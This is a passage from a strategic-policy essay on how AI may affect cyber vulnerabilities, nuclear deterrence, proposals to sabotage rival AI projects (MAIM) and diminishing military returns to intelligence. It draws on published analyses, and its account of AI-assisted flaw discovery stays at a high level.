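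Its proponents do not expect endless escalation. They consider cyberspace stable overall, according to a book review for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Fischerkeller and Harknett have also argued that rivals in constant contact can develop a tacit understanding of which operations are acceptable.

Jason Healey, a cyber conflict scholar at Columbia University, questioned this in 2019, arguing that American operations might persuade rivals to hold back but might also provoke more operations in return. In Richardson's terms, Healey worried that k is high. Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen made a stronger case for restraint that year in *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*. They studied about 270 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 and found that most were limited and few led to escalation. They concluded that states were already showing restraint and that a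 more aggressive American policy could upset it.

The same record can support either side. Fischerkeller and his co-authors also say that daily cyber competition between nuclear powers has not escalated, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested cyber operations in a military crisis between nuclear-armed peers. A state can also refrain from using a capability while preparing to use it. In February 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese hackers had kept access to some critical infrastructure networks for at least five years, and judged that the hackers were preparing for disruptive attacks in a future crisis.

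States may hold back partly because using a capability would reveal it. Suppose a state expects a crisis next year, when an operation would be worth three times as much as it is today. If the capability has a one-in-four chance of expiring before then, waiting is worth 2.25 times as much as using it now. If the chance is three in four, waiting is worth only 0.75 times as much. Shorter lifetimes could therefore lead states to use capabilities sooner, even if they became no more hostile.

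### Faster discovery and repair with AI

The largest public test so far of AI's effect on these lifetimes involves PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers found worrying bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they did not seem exploitable. In 2026 the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to show that the bugs could be exploited. The work took two weeks, according to *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (Tom's Hardware). Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that Calif found the first flaw in August and that a team at Wiz, a security company owned by Google, independently found both critical flaws within weeks. PHP's developers released emergency patches on 21 October.

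The two teams found the same flaw within weeks, much sooner than RAND's rediscovery rate of less than 1 per cent in 90 days would suggest. This is only one case, and PHP is an unusually attractive place to look for flaws. But both teams used the same OpenAI model, though Wiz also used other models, and similar models searching the same code may tend to find the same flaws. If AI reduced the average time to rediscovery to six months, a secret flaw would have about a 39 per cent chance of being rediscovered within 90 days.

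This would shorten the life of an attacker's stock but also make slow repairs more dangerous. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work with PHP's maintainers and security companies to prepare a response. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attack attempts came four days before the patches were released. A suspected Chinese group later used AI to help take control of 25 servers and target a network affiliated with the US government, according to *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026).

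Attackers exploited the flaws, but mass attacks had still not appeared by late October, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The flaws did not expire everywhere at once, because many servers ran outdated versions of PHP. Patches are not always final either. In November another flaw reopened the same attack path, as Arghire (2026) reports in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*.

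AI's overall effect on attackers depends on how fast they find flaws as well as how long those flaws remain usable. If AI let a state find flaws three times as fast but halved their average life, its stock would grow by 50 per cent. If their life fell to a quarter, the stock would shrink by 25 per cent. Neither outcome is certain, partly because nobody knows how many flaws remain. Ablon and Bogart thought the low rediscovery rate could mean either that flaws were plentiful or that they were very hard to find. If flaws are scarce, defenders with AI could eventually repair most of them. If they are plentiful, or if developers add new ones as fast as they repair old ones, attackers can keep replacing what they lose.

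The balance between attackers and defenders will probably vary between targets. A large technology company can use AI to find a flaw and then install the repair within hours. A small hospital may run the same software for years without an update, so finding flaws faster helps attackers more than it helps the hospital. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage OpenAI plan for handling flaws found by AI, in which a program's maintainers decide who learns about a flaw first. OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its cyber programme for defenders with few resources, but such measures help only if somebody installs the patches.

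### Secret weaknesses in encryption

A weakness in an encryption method can take much longer to repair than a flaw in one program, because thousands of products may rely on that method. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to these findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They saw no immediate threat to the public.

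Restricting the findings gives organisations time to change their encryption, but it also leaves the weaknesses open to anyone who already knows of them. A government that knows of them has to choose between keeping a capability and protecting its own citizens, as it does with a zero-day flaw. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, the advantage of keeping the findings secret can also expire when a rival makes the same discovery, and the government may not know when that happens.

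### Whether AI models expire

The advantage of having an AI model that a rival can't match expires when the rival catches up, though the model itself still works even after the rival releases a better one. If a follower matches each new model after six months, the leader has to produce a better one at least every six months to stay ahead continuously. Each model's advantage could be brief even if the leader's overall advantage compounds.

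A model that finds software flaws can also lose offensive value even if no rival builds a better one. Once defenders have run it on their own code and fixed the flaws it found, an attacker with the same model will find less to exploit. Developers can speed this up by giving defenders access first. The repairs may last much longer than the model's lead, since most will still work after the model is obsolete.

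## Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

A state that falls behind in AI may not have to catch up if its nuclear weapons still protect it. North Korea has resisted countries with far larger arsenals, and a secure second strike might similarly let a government tolerate inferior AI. To deter an attack on its own territory, it would need only enough AI to keep its nuclear forces safe. But a sufficient level of AI exists only if a rival with much better AI cannot disarm the state.

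### What disarming a nuclear state would take

In his chapter of the book by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon doubts that any AI, from current models to superintelligence, could reliably undo nuclear deterrence. To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, a state would have to destroy virtually all of the rival's weapons before launch or stop virtually all of them from reaching their targets.

A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, silos, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Fearon points out that thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right. If a plan needs all of its 1,000 independent steps to work, and each has a 99.99 per cent chance of working, the plan has about a 90 per cent chance of success. With 5,000 steps, the chance falls to 61 per cent. Backups would improve these odds, but one wrong assumption could make hundreds of steps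 fail together.

The attacker wouldn't know the odds of success, because nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real target. An air traffic system is also complex, but it runs every day and its managers can learn from its failures. AI could produce better simulations of a nuclear strike, but they would still depend on guesses about the rival's forces. Fearon sees no good way to tell whether the simulations had become more accurate or just more misleading.

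Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed the same problem on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026. They consider cyberattacks on nuclear command networks the most plausible way for AI to weaken retaliation, and the hardest to assess. An attacker can't safely test its software on those networks, because the rival might mistake the test for the start of a war. Even a successful cyberattack might only delay retaliation, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the rival recovered. Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry letters from the prime minister that may order retaliation if the captain concludes that an attack has destroyed the country.

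*Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), by Edward Geist of RAND, examines whether AI could make a disarming strike possible. To find hidden weapons, an attacker has to combine faint and conflicting readings from many sensors into one reliable picture. Fearon reports that Geist thinks this problem may be beyond any computer, even a quantum one, because too much information is missing, and that defenders can make it harder still by using decoys. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far.

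Geist's work on deception supports the more modest claim that AI can help countries both hide weapons and find them. Suppose a country mixes 100 real launchers with 900 convincing decoys. An attacker that can't tell them apart has to hit all 1,000 targets. If its AI identifies 99 per cent of the real launchers, one still survives. A single surviving submarine would be much worse for the attacker, since Winter-Levy says it could carry as many as 200 warheads.

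Many of these countermeasures don't require advanced AI. A country can hang netting over roads or drive its launchers faster. It can also choose their routes at random, so that no AI could predict them without observing the choice. Fearon's co-author Andrew Lim suggests that if AI ever made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, Russia could keep its missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States in Lake Superior, where enemy anti-submarine forces could not follow.

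Missile defence would have to stop whatever survived a first strike. Fearon thinks a near-perfect defence is even less likely than a perfect first strike. Its builders could not test it against a full-scale attack, and the other side could add decoys and missiles that change course in flight. A state could also deliver nuclear weapons by sea or hide them near their targets in advance, so even a perfect missile defence would not make a country safe.

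### Could AI make the attack affordable?

Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation argues that deterrence has lasted because a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. He thinks AI could do most of the intellectual work in designing and making military hardware by the mid-2030s, and cut its cost by a factor of ten. The leading country could then afford large networks of satellites and underwater drones to track its rival's weapons, along with tens of thousands of interceptors in space. More accurate weapons with smaller warheads might also reduce the deaths from a first strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands, weakening a moral objection to it.

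His argument depends on how much each side must spend to offset the other's purchases. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the attacker has the advantage. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the laggard's missile still cost $1 million, the advantage would shift to the defender.

But that would be a hundredfold cut. With the tenfold cut he forecasts, the interceptor would cost $1 million, the same as the missile. Even a tenfold cut would be hard to achieve. Pimpale uses the accounts of two space launch companies, where research and development take 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales take another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all of this work for nothing, production would still cost 31 to 51 per cent of the original total. For a tenfold cut, production costs would also have to fall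 by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Some of that is possible, since production includes a lot of engineering work, and Pimpale expects larger savings on defence products because they involve more paperwork.

Space-based defence also needs far more interceptors than there are missiles to stop. The American Physical Society's estimate for North Korea implies about 1,600 interceptors per missile. At $100,000 each, they would cost $160 million. The same interceptors could stop missiles launched from elsewhere, so the cost per missile would be lower against a rival whose launchers were widely scattered. But a rival could respond by firing many missiles from one region.

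*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* makes a broader case against relying on nuclear weapons. It argues that if the United States had acquired a modern intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still depended on bombers, Washington would have been strongly tempted to strike before Moscow could diversify its forces. In reality, new weapons arrived slowly enough for both sides to adapt. The essay predicts that superintelligence will produce years or decades of military progress at once. A nuclear arsenal would then mainly give a state time to improve its AI and protect its second strike, and a state with no AI industry could not use that time well.

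Even so, the essay argues that the United States probably could not disarm China. China has its own AI industry and could probably keep Washington uncertain enough about a first strike to gain time for further improvements. Russia has a huge arsenal but can barely compete in AI, and the essay predicts that its economy and forces will become obsolete unless a country such as China supplies it with models and computing power. It describes the smaller nuclear powers as the most vulnerable to a disarming strike, because they have fewer weapons and fewer ways to hide them.

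If the essay is right, a state that trails in AI needs enough of it to adapt as fast as the leader improves, so how much it needs depends partly on how much the leader has. China probably has a good chance of adapting fast enough, because its released models are about six months behind the best American ones. States without an AI industry might also get some of what they need from models that anyone can download, since improving a decoy is much easier than finding every submarine.

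Deterrence also depends on what the attacker is afraid to lose. A reader of the essay objected that AI systems could be dispersed and restored from copies, so an AI in charge of a country might accept 99 per cent destruction if its enemy lost everything. The author replied that a state that cares about its civilians would attack only if it were almost certain to escape catastrophic retaliation. But once machines do most of a country's work, leaders with safe bunkers may have less reason to protect the population.

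### Permanent loss, a temporary window and fear

A country would permanently lose its second strike only if its rival could always find and destroy its weapons, whatever the country did to protect them. A temporary window of vulnerability is easier to imagine. Winter-Levy thinks it depends on whether a state can turn AI progress into a military advantage faster than other states can adapt. Suppose an American breakthrough makes China's mobile launchers much easier to find. If the United States needs 12 months to turn this into a usable plan and China needs 18 months to respond, there is a six-month window. If the United States needs two years, there is no window because China will already have responded.

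Secrecy could lengthen the window. If China took a year to notice the breakthrough, it would finish its response after 30 months, and the window would last 18 months instead of six. Winter-Levy notes that rivals can see a huge network of sensors or interceptors under construction, but may not notice that an intelligence agency has become much better at interpreting the images it already collects.

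A window would not necessarily lead to an attack. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty, and would stake American cities on it. Fearon also thinks a premeditated strike unlikely. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each government fears the other is about to fire first.

AI could still matter even if it never made a disarming strike possible. If it raised the share of a 300-warhead arsenal that an attacker could destroy from 90 to 98 per cent, the number of surviving warheads would fall from 30 to six. Such a change could revive the Cold War dispute over damage limitation.

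Fear can lead to an attack even if no window exists. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the same book as Fearon, argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. A government that expects a rival's AI to threaten its survival may attack the rival's AI projects while it still can. Japan went to war in 1941 out of desperation, and Mueller finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI would feel a similar desperation. But China might instead let the United States build AGI first, then copy the results and try to make better use of them. Its leaders may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

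Mueller advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate the military potential of AGI if its rival feels insecure. This advice is hard to follow, because AI companies attract investment by making large claims about the technology and influence public expectations more than the government does.

Fear can also change how states handle their nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that a government worried about losing its leaders in a surprise attack might let more people order a launch, or build a system that launches automatically unless someone regularly cancels it. Such measures make retaliation more certain but accidental war more likely, so a laggard might keep its second strike and still be less safe than before. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association warns that bringing AI into nuclear command could add to the danger by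 leaving commanders less time for judgement. More and more governments agree that humans must authorise any nuclear launch, but they have not agreed on what that requires.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

If governments can't be sure that nuclear deterrence will survive superintelligence, they may try to stop each other from building it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. Each state would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed close to giving its owner overwhelming power. The sabotage would start with covert interference and could go as far as physical attacks on data centres. If each state expected this, none would gain much from racing ahead.

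Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because it does not depend on retaliation. A state would act before its rival had attacked anyone, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear programme. They see this as self-defence, because a state that alone had superintelligence could dominate all the others. MAIM treats AI as a relative capability, in that it would try to prevent either side from getting dangerously far ahead rather than establish how much AI is enough.

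For the threat of sabotage to deter, each state has to see what its rival is doing. Data centres are hard to hide because they are large and give off a lot of heat. But Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that an outsider could judge how dangerous the AI inside them was. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that developers' security would also have to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists, but weak enough for rival governments to observe and sabotage the work. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. David Abecassis objects in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish activity that it needs inspections to detect.

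States would also need to know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at a large fleet of AIs doing AI research without human help. But AI is taking over research gradually. The share of short research tasks that OpenAI's agents could finish alone doubled in seven months without any obvious moment for a rival to act. Abecassis fears that once research was fully automated, progress might be too fast for anyone to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts leave months or years to intervene, and that a vague threat can still deter. They point out that nobody has taken down the American power grid, although the United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response. But automated research would be harder to identify than a national blackout, and two governments could honestly disagree about whether a laboratory had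 achieved it.

Sabotage may also have to succeed repeatedly. If a state can destroy three months of its rival's progress every year, the rival still gains nine months a year, so a three-year project takes about four. To stop the project, the saboteur would have to undo progress as fast as the rival made it. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably hit only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games he has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's AI projects but only slow them down. Hendrycks and Khoja think a delay of several years would still be useful if governments used the time to agree on verified limits.

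If covert sabotage stopped working, a state would have to give up or threaten something more violent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better security could leave MAIM dependent on threats of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would carry out such threats. In 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and it would presumably take a missile attack on its data centres even more seriously. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself, and that agreeing in advance on milder steps would reduce them.

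MAIM is also hard to separate from the nuclear deterrence it is supposed to replace. If Chinese leaders trust their second-strike capability, they have little reason to risk war over an American data centre. If they have lost confidence in it, they have a stronger motive to attack but less protection against American retaliation. MAIM is most plausible when a state still has a second-strike capability but expects to lose it.

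Researchers at RAND have suggested less threatening alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. This strategy is closer to a second strike than MAIM is, because it aims to let a country survive its rival's success. It also conflicts with MAIM, which requires AI projects to stay vulnerable. Mueller doubts that Washington could easily keep American data centres deliberately vulnerable, since they are numerous and belong to several private companies.

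### What nuclear weapons do not protect

Even a perfectly secure second strike protects only what a state would risk nuclear war to keep. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Washington could not credibly threaten nuclear war over it. Goldstein and Salib expect a country with AGI to become much better at winning proxy wars like the one in Ukraine. They argue that if China won the race to AGI, the United States could still defend its own territory but would lose much of its power to intervene elsewhere, for example in the South China Sea.

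A related problem, which strategists call the stability-instability paradox, is that a smaller war may seem safer to start if neither side expects it to turn nuclear. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recommends carefully applying this and other Cold War ideas to AI. Better AI could give a state more opportunities to fight such wars. Fearon compares better AI to the drones that helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and accepts that China might benefit from better targeting in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. But he expects AI to favour defenders once both sides have it, because attacking troops have to expose themselves as they advance.

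A leader could also make a series of small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war. Suppose a state would risk war rather than lose 10 per cent of its territory and influence at once, but its rival takes 2 per cent of what is left each time. After ten demands, the state has lost 18 per cent. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers this a plausible way to overcome a nuclear power, but notes that it is hard to know which demand will provoke retaliation. The threatened state might put up with several serious losses and then react violently to a minor insult.

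Nuclear weapons do even less to prevent economic decline. The bomb has helped protect North Korea's government but has not made the country rich. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads when it collapsed. If AI made the American and Chinese economies grow much faster than Russia's, Russia could remain safe from invasion while its allies and customers turned to richer countries.

Fearon worries most about subversion and about individuals or small groups using AI to make biological weapons. Deterrence works only against an attacker that the victim can identify and that has something to lose. A government that can threaten to destroy an invader's capital has no useful way to threaten an unknown person who releases a virus, or thousands of anonymous accounts that persuade its citizens not to trust one another.

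## Diminishing military returns to intelligence

A government with a secure second strike still has reasons to want better AI, such as winning smaller wars and identifying unknown attackers. Those reasons would weaken if AI reached a level beyond which making it smarter added little military power. The returns to intelligence are the extra military power a state gains by making its AI smarter. They diminish if each equal improvement adds less than the one before, and are zero if further improvement adds nothing.

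Suppose I measures how intelligent a state's AI is and P measures the military power it provides, up to a maximum of 100. Nobody has a scale like this, but a simple formula shows how diminishing returns would affect a race:

P = 100 × I / (I + 10)

| Follower's AI (I) | Leader's AI (I) | Follower's power (P) | Leader's power (P) | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 50 | 67 | 17 |
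| 40 | 80 | 80 | 89 | 9 |
| 90 | 180 | 90 | 95 | 5 |

The leader's AI is twice as intelligent as the follower's in every row, but its advantage in power shrinks from 17 points to 5. A better model always helps a little, but at some point a government might decide that the gain is not worth the price.

Performance on some tasks has a ceiling. *The Singularity May Be Near*, a 2017 reply to a sceptic of runaway AI progress, gives the example of checkers. Once a computer has worked out the best way to play, more intelligence cannot improve its results. War includes many tasks, however, and reaching the ceiling on one is little evidence about the others. In a report on how AI could change warfare, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) examine four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.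 An army could have all the AI it needed to plan its supply routes and still want a better model for finding the enemy.

### Opponents who choose at random

In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player who tosses the coin instead of choosing wins half the time on average, even against a superintelligence, because there is no pattern to predict.

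A commander must send each convoy down one of two roads. If 60 per cent of the convoys go north, an ambusher who notices the pattern can wait there and catch that 60 per cent. If the commander tosses a coin for each convoy, the ambusher catches only half. Better AI therefore helps against a predictable opponent, but the opponent can easily remove that advantage by choosing at random.

Randomising well takes some thought if the choices are not equally good. Suppose a convoy can deliver 100 tonnes by the north road or 50 by the south, but delivers nothing if ambushed. If the commander chooses by coin toss, an enemy who always waits on the north road can hold the average delivery to 25 tonnes. If a third of the convoys go north, the average is 33 tonnes, whichever road the enemy watches. Working out this mix helps the commander, but no further thought can guarantee a better average.

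The general result is the minimax theorem, which *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) applies to a contest between an attacker and a defender. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, each side has a mix of moves that guarantees it a certain average result, however clever its opponent. But in that model both sides know all the possible moves and what each is worth. In war, an AI might invent a new move, such as watching both roads with a drone to see which one the convoy takes. The ambusher could also hire a second team. Randomisation limits what a state can gain by predicting its enemy, but offers much less protection against better sensors or larger forces.

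Weisiger (2025), a political scientist writing for Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks this limit matters a great deal in practice. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that armies learn to be unpredictable because war punishes those that don't, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of the time. Germany's defeat of France in 1940, which looks like a triumph of planning, depended on the Allies believing that the main attack would come through the Low Countries. If they had realised sooner that it was coming through the Ardennes, they might have cut off and surrounded the German army. Weisiger thinks AGI might have found the best available plan, but that even this plan would have been a gamble.

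### Delays that thinking can't remove

Suppose a military operation takes ten hours, of which commanders and their staff spend four deciding what to do. Loading trucks, moving troops and refuelling take the other six. If AI made all the decisions instantly, the operation would still take six hours, so it would be only 1.67 times as fast.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If thinking takes a share f of the time and AI makes it s times as fast, the whole operation speeds up by

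1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of time spent thinking | Overall speed with thinking twice as fast | With thinking ten times as fast | With instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 6.90 | 20 |

In the ten-hour operation, a military whose AI thinks ten times as fast as people can move at 94 per cent of the speed of a rival whose AI thinks instantly. The difference would be much larger in an operation that was almost all thinking, as searching software for flaws may be. Landing an army on a defended coast is almost all physical action, so faster AI should bring larger returns in cyber operations than in an invasion.

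Supplies can impose a similar limit. Suppose a country's factories deliver 10,000 attack drones a month and one in ten hits its target. Better AI might raise that to one in two, giving 5,000 hits instead of 1,000. Perfect AI could only double that to 10,000, and any further gain would require more drones. Weisiger expects this problem to be severe in a war between major powers, because weapons are so destructive that no system would survive for long near the front. How quickly a country could replace its losses would limit what even AGI could achieve there.

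### Missing information and hard calculations

An AI also can't infer what its evidence does not contain. Suppose one in ten objects in a satellite image is a real missile launcher and the rest are decoys. If a launcher is three times as likely as a decoy to give off a particular heat signal, an object giving off that signal has a 25 per cent chance of being real. A less capable analyst might get this figure wrong, but a superintelligence with the same evidence could not improve on it. It would need another observation, which the enemy would also be trying to make misleading.

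Prediction is harder still in systems where small differences grow quickly. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that chaos makes some important facts about the future unknowable at any level of intelligence, because nobody can measure the present with perfect precision. If an initial error doubles every day, each thousandfold improvement in measurement precision extends a reliable forecast by only about ten days.

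Some calculations also show diminishing returns to computing power. If the work of finding the best plan doubles with every target added, a computer 1,000 times as fast can handle only about ten more targets in the same time. The computer scientist Toby Walsh argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that even exponential improvements in computing cannot overcome such problems, and that some problems cannot be solved by any computer. In RAND's *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), Geist and Moon propose a preliminary framework for identifying the fundamental limits on AGI.

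These limits are less restrictive than they sound. Walsh acknowledges that many of them concern the worst case, and that AI researchers routinely find good shortcuts for problems that are intractable in theory. *10 quick takes about AGI* adds that an AI might exploit a regularity in one particular problem, settle for an approximate answer or avoid the problem. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) likewise expects a very capable AI to undermine the assumptions behind a limit rather than break the limit. For example, an attacker who can't break a code may still be able to steal the key.

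Complexity may also be the wrong reason to expect flat returns. Finding the shortest delivery route is hard, for example, but better AI has little left to gain there because software can already find routes very close to the shortest possible for many practical problems.

Current models fall well short of the theoretical limits on using incomplete evidence. *WARBENCH* (March 2026) tested language models on 136 military scenarios and found that their decisions became much worse when information was missing. All of them also did badly when given highly contradictory reports, whatever their size or general ability. Even a perfect commander would do worse with less information, but the models were often confident in their mistakes, which suggests a weakness that better models could correct. The results are therefore better evidence of room for improvement than of a limit.

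### How armies use their forces

In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that how an army uses its forces usually matters more than how many it has or how advanced its weapons are. During the First World War, armies learned to survive modern firepower by spreading out, using cover and moving in small groups while their artillery suppressed the enemy. Defenders learned to hold positions in depth and keep reserves behind them. Biddle called these methods the modern system.

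Biddle tested this on battles whose results differed from what numbers and technology would suggest. In March 1918, German troops broke through shallow British defences without a large advantage in either. In July 1944, the British attacked near Caen in Operation Goodwood with far more tanks than the Germans and support from heavy bombers, but deep German defences stopped them. If he is right, the value of better AI depends on whether the enemy knows how to fight this way.

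Weisiger similarly writes of AGI that "all the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense". An AI might find the way through with the fewest losses, but it would still take some. He accepts that drone swarms or sensors that reveal the whole battlefield could in principle overturn this. In Ukraine, however, each side has countered the other's drones with jammers and netting. He expects an army with AGI to gain less against another advanced military than against one unprepared for modern war.

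But intelligence is also how an army learns to use its forces well. A good AI adviser could help a badly trained army spread out, hide and coordinate its artillery, but it would be less useful to an army that already did these things. Much of the gain might therefore go to weaker militaries, and a model much less capable than the best might be enough to provide it.

A government can win battles without achieving its political goals. Weisiger points out that a lack of military power was not why the United States failed to remake Afghanistan and Iraq. He doubts that AI could find messages to persuade people to act against their core interests, and thinks suspicion of AI propaganda might harden resistance to an occupier. The political returns to intelligence could therefore flatten before the military returns do.

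### Why a ceiling may not last

Most of these limits assume that a state's weapons, sensors and factories are fixed, but a sufficiently capable AI could help to change all three. In the ten-hour operation, AI that made every decision instantly would still leave six hours of loading, driving and refuelling. If it also designed machines that did this work in three hours, the operation would be 3.3 times as fast, twice the maximum possible from faster decisions alone.

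Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the broadest case of this kind in *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He imagines a billion superintelligent scientists inventing weapons while robots build more robot factories, until the leading country can produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He thinks its economy could plausibly grow by tens of per cent a year. At 30 per cent, it would be nearly 14 times as large after a decade, and about ten times as large as a rival that started at the same size and grew by 3 per cent a year. Such a lead might matter more than any tactical advantage in a contest that depended on quantity.

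Aschenbrenner admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow this growth. Factories need land, minerals and electricity, and a new weapon needs testing. Weisiger's limits are therefore more convincing for a war of a few weeks than for a competition of ten years. But over a decade, the follower also has more time to copy the leader's machines.

A small advantage can also decide the result, even when returns diminish. In the last row of the first table, the leader has only about 5 per cent more power than the follower. Under the contest formula used earlier for drone squadrons, that lead gives it a 51 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, but a 74 per cent chance if m is 20. Small advantages also add up over many encounters. A side with a 60 per cent chance of winning each of 25 battles has about an 85 per cent chance of winning most of them. Weisiger may be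 right that a perfect intelligence would often lose individual battles, but it could still be very likely to win a war made up of many.

### A sudden jump

Returns may also be uneven. Decades of research in nuclear physics added almost nothing to any army's strength until the first atomic bombs were ready in 1945. Someone measuring the military value of that research in 1940 might reasonably have concluded that it had levelled off.

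Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND raised a similar possibility in February 2025, when they listed "wonder weapons" first among five national security problems that AGI would create. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee that March, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of human programmers. The Washington Times (2025) reported his warning that AGI might bring the "sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon".

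This was a warning about a possibility, and nobody can say in advance what such a weapon would be. Weisiger thinks AGI is most likely to outperform people by a wide margin in cyberspace, but he doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless there. Some critical systems are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks, and he writes that AGI would have no reliable way to reach them. Air gaps can fail, and Stuxnet probably entered Iran's isolated nuclear facilities on infected USB sticks. But the worm damaged only some of the centrifuges, and a decisive weapon would have to work against thousands of different systems at once.

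Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, is suspicious of the excitement around AGI partly because people define it in so many ways. Some mean AI that matches people, while others mean AI that exceeds them at everything or just at economically useful work. This vagueness also makes it hard to disprove the claim that AI will produce a wonder weapon, because if one level of AI fails to produce it, a believer can expect it from the next.

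### Forecasters and robots

Forecasting contests test how AI performs when nobody has complete information. If AI matched professional forecasters, both could be near the limit of what anyone can predict, or AI could still be improving and might go on to forecast much better than people. A contest against people can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't compare AI with the best possible forecast. A better test would be to give successive models the same questions. If each new model improved on the previous one by less, even after models had surpassed the best human forecasters, that would suggest a ceiling.

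Even if this ceiling exists, it would be a ceiling on forecasting public events, where the people and institutions involved are not usually trying to deceive a particular forecaster. An enemy commander is trying to deceive the other side, and may change plans after learning that it has guessed them. AI that forecasts as well as professionals could help a government judge whether a crisis was likely to become a war, but that skill is much weaker evidence that AI could find a hidden submarine.

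Robotics is more relevant to the bottlenecks because robots could take over loading, driving and manufacturing, but they would have to be very reliable. A robot with a 60 per cent success rate on each step would complete a five-step job about 8 per cent of the time, while one with a 95 per cent rate would complete it about 77 per cent of the time. Success in a factory would be better evidence of how countries might produce weapons than of how robots would fight, since factory robots don't face jamming or enemy fire. It would make Aschenbrenner's robot factories somewhat more plausible, but doing one job on a production line is much easier than building and running a factory without people.

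### Would flat returns end the race?

Diminishing returns would reduce the pressure to race only if they affected both sides. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, consider how AI could affect deterrence and the projection of force. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) describes two cases from the paper. If AI brings gradual benefits, the country that is behind has little reason to attack, because it would lose more from a war than from falling somewhat further behind. If AI brings an abrupt and decisive advantage, that country may feel it has to strike before it is permanently inferior. Diminishing returns for the leader alone would not reassure a follower that could still make large gains from more intelligence.

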